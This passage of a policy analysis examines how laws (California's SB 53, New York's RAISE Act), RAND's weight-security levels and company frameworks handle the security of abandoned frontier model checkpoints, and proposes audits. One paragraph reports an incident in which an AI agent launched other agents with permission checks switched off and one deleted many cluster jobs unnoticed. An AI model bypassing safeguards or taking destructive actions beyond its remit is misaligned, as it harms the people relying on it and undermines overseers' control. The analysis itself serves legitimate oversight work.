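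The code also exempts a model if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A company would need to retest an old checkpoint before relying on this exemption.

### California names unreleased weights

SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company uses cybersecurity to protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, however, do not cover threats from the most sophisticated insiders.

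The wording does not distinguish between a model awaiting release and one the company has abandoned, so on a natural reading it covers both. But SB 53 lets the company choose its own practices. A company could comply by describing its security in general terms, without setting an expiry date for access or counting its stored checkpoints.

The compute threshold may also exclude some failures. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token if the model uses all its parameters. The run in the example would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations if the lab had finished it:

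6 × 10¹² parameters × 2 × 10¹³ tokens = 1.2 × 10²⁶

The lab stopped two-thirds of the way through training, after about 8 × 10²⁵ operations. The finished model would have been above California's threshold, but the abandoned one may be below it. The abandoned model would still be far above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If someone copied a shelved checkpoint and did nothing visible with it, the state might never learn of the theft.

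New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will add little about failed checkpoints specifically. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments agreed with her brought it close to SB 53. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered derivatives more directly, counting a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute.

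Company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. The laws now influence the frameworks too. Anthropic covers legal requirements that differ from its policy in separate documents, so a gap in the policy doesn't prove that the company has no rule.

### RAND's security levels

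In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues. The report contains the most widely used scale for weight security, which ranks security by the strongest attacker that a lab can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the lab can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders |
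| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The study also identified about 40 ways to attack a lab's weights, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. RAND followed the study with a shorter playbook for companies later in 2024.

The scale rates security by the attackers a system can stop, whether or not the model is a product, so it is easy to apply to a failed checkpoint. But a lab has to apply it to every copy. If the main store meets SL4 and a forgotten copy sits on a server that meets SL1, an amateur may be able to steal the model. Accordingly, RAND advised labs to move all copies of their weights onto a small number of closely monitored systems and to give fewer people access.

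In its policy, Anthropic uses the same scale to recommend that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to SL4 for models that could help a well-resourced team develop new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate AI research. Anthropic does not commit to reaching SL4 on its own. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can currently stop the most capable state attackers.

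ASL-3 and SL3 are meant to stop similar outside attackers, but SL3 also covers insiders. That difference matters for a shelved checkpoint because the people most likely to know it exists work for the lab.

### What the companies would probably reply

A company could fairly say that it needs no special rules for failed checkpoints. If its security covers all weights by default, a separate rule for one category would add paperwork but no protection. It could also refuse to give details, because a list of stored models and who can open them would help a thief.

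An incident in April 2026 gives this some support. Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key for several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, and could use that model for about two weeks. This may be the same break-in that Bloomberg reported. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had reached any weights. The controls against copying the model therefore appear to have worked, even though the contractors got past the controls on using it.

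Another incident shows why a default can't be assumed to hold. An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company was not logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff noticed only because the jobs had disappeared. There is no sign that the agents touched model weights, but they were working outside controls that were supposed to be routine.

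Anthropic's August report also lists ten security controls, including approval by two people, and mentions exceptions or limits to six of them. Anthropic withheld from the public version what the exceptions and limits are and which controls they affect. They may have nothing to do with old checkpoints, but an exception to two-person approval for research storage, for example, would matter a great deal.

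A company could support its claim without revealing anything useful to a thief. It could publish the number of checkpoints it stores above a certain size, the share with a named owner, and the median number of accounts that can read each checkpoint. It could report these figures separately for current and shelved models, so readers could see whether access shrinks when a project ends.

An outside audit would be stronger evidence. An auditor could choose 300 checkpoints at random from the company's storage and check who can open each one, whether it is encrypted, and whether its last load appears in the logs. If all 300 passed, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the stored checkpoints would fail. The auditor would have to sample from the storage systems themselves, because a list of known models would omit any the company had forgotten.

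### What outside assessors can now see

Independent assessors have much more access than they did a year ago, but mostly to models in use. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the four participating companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, says that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire now work inside the company. They evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Each has an agreed scope and a secure on-site workspace, and the arrangements include discussions with employees. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

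Assessors could learn a lot about failed checkpoints by talking to staff, since engineers know which old models people still load. But the subjects OpenAI announced do not include checking stored weights, so an assessor would need the agreed scope to cover it. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident were similarly limited because their agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about IM1's training.

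Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review. Reviewers receive the report with almost nothing removed and publish their assessment, including whether the redactions were reasonable. They could therefore learn which six security controls have exceptions. But the report covers models in use, and the policy doesn't give reviewers a right to search the company's storage for others.
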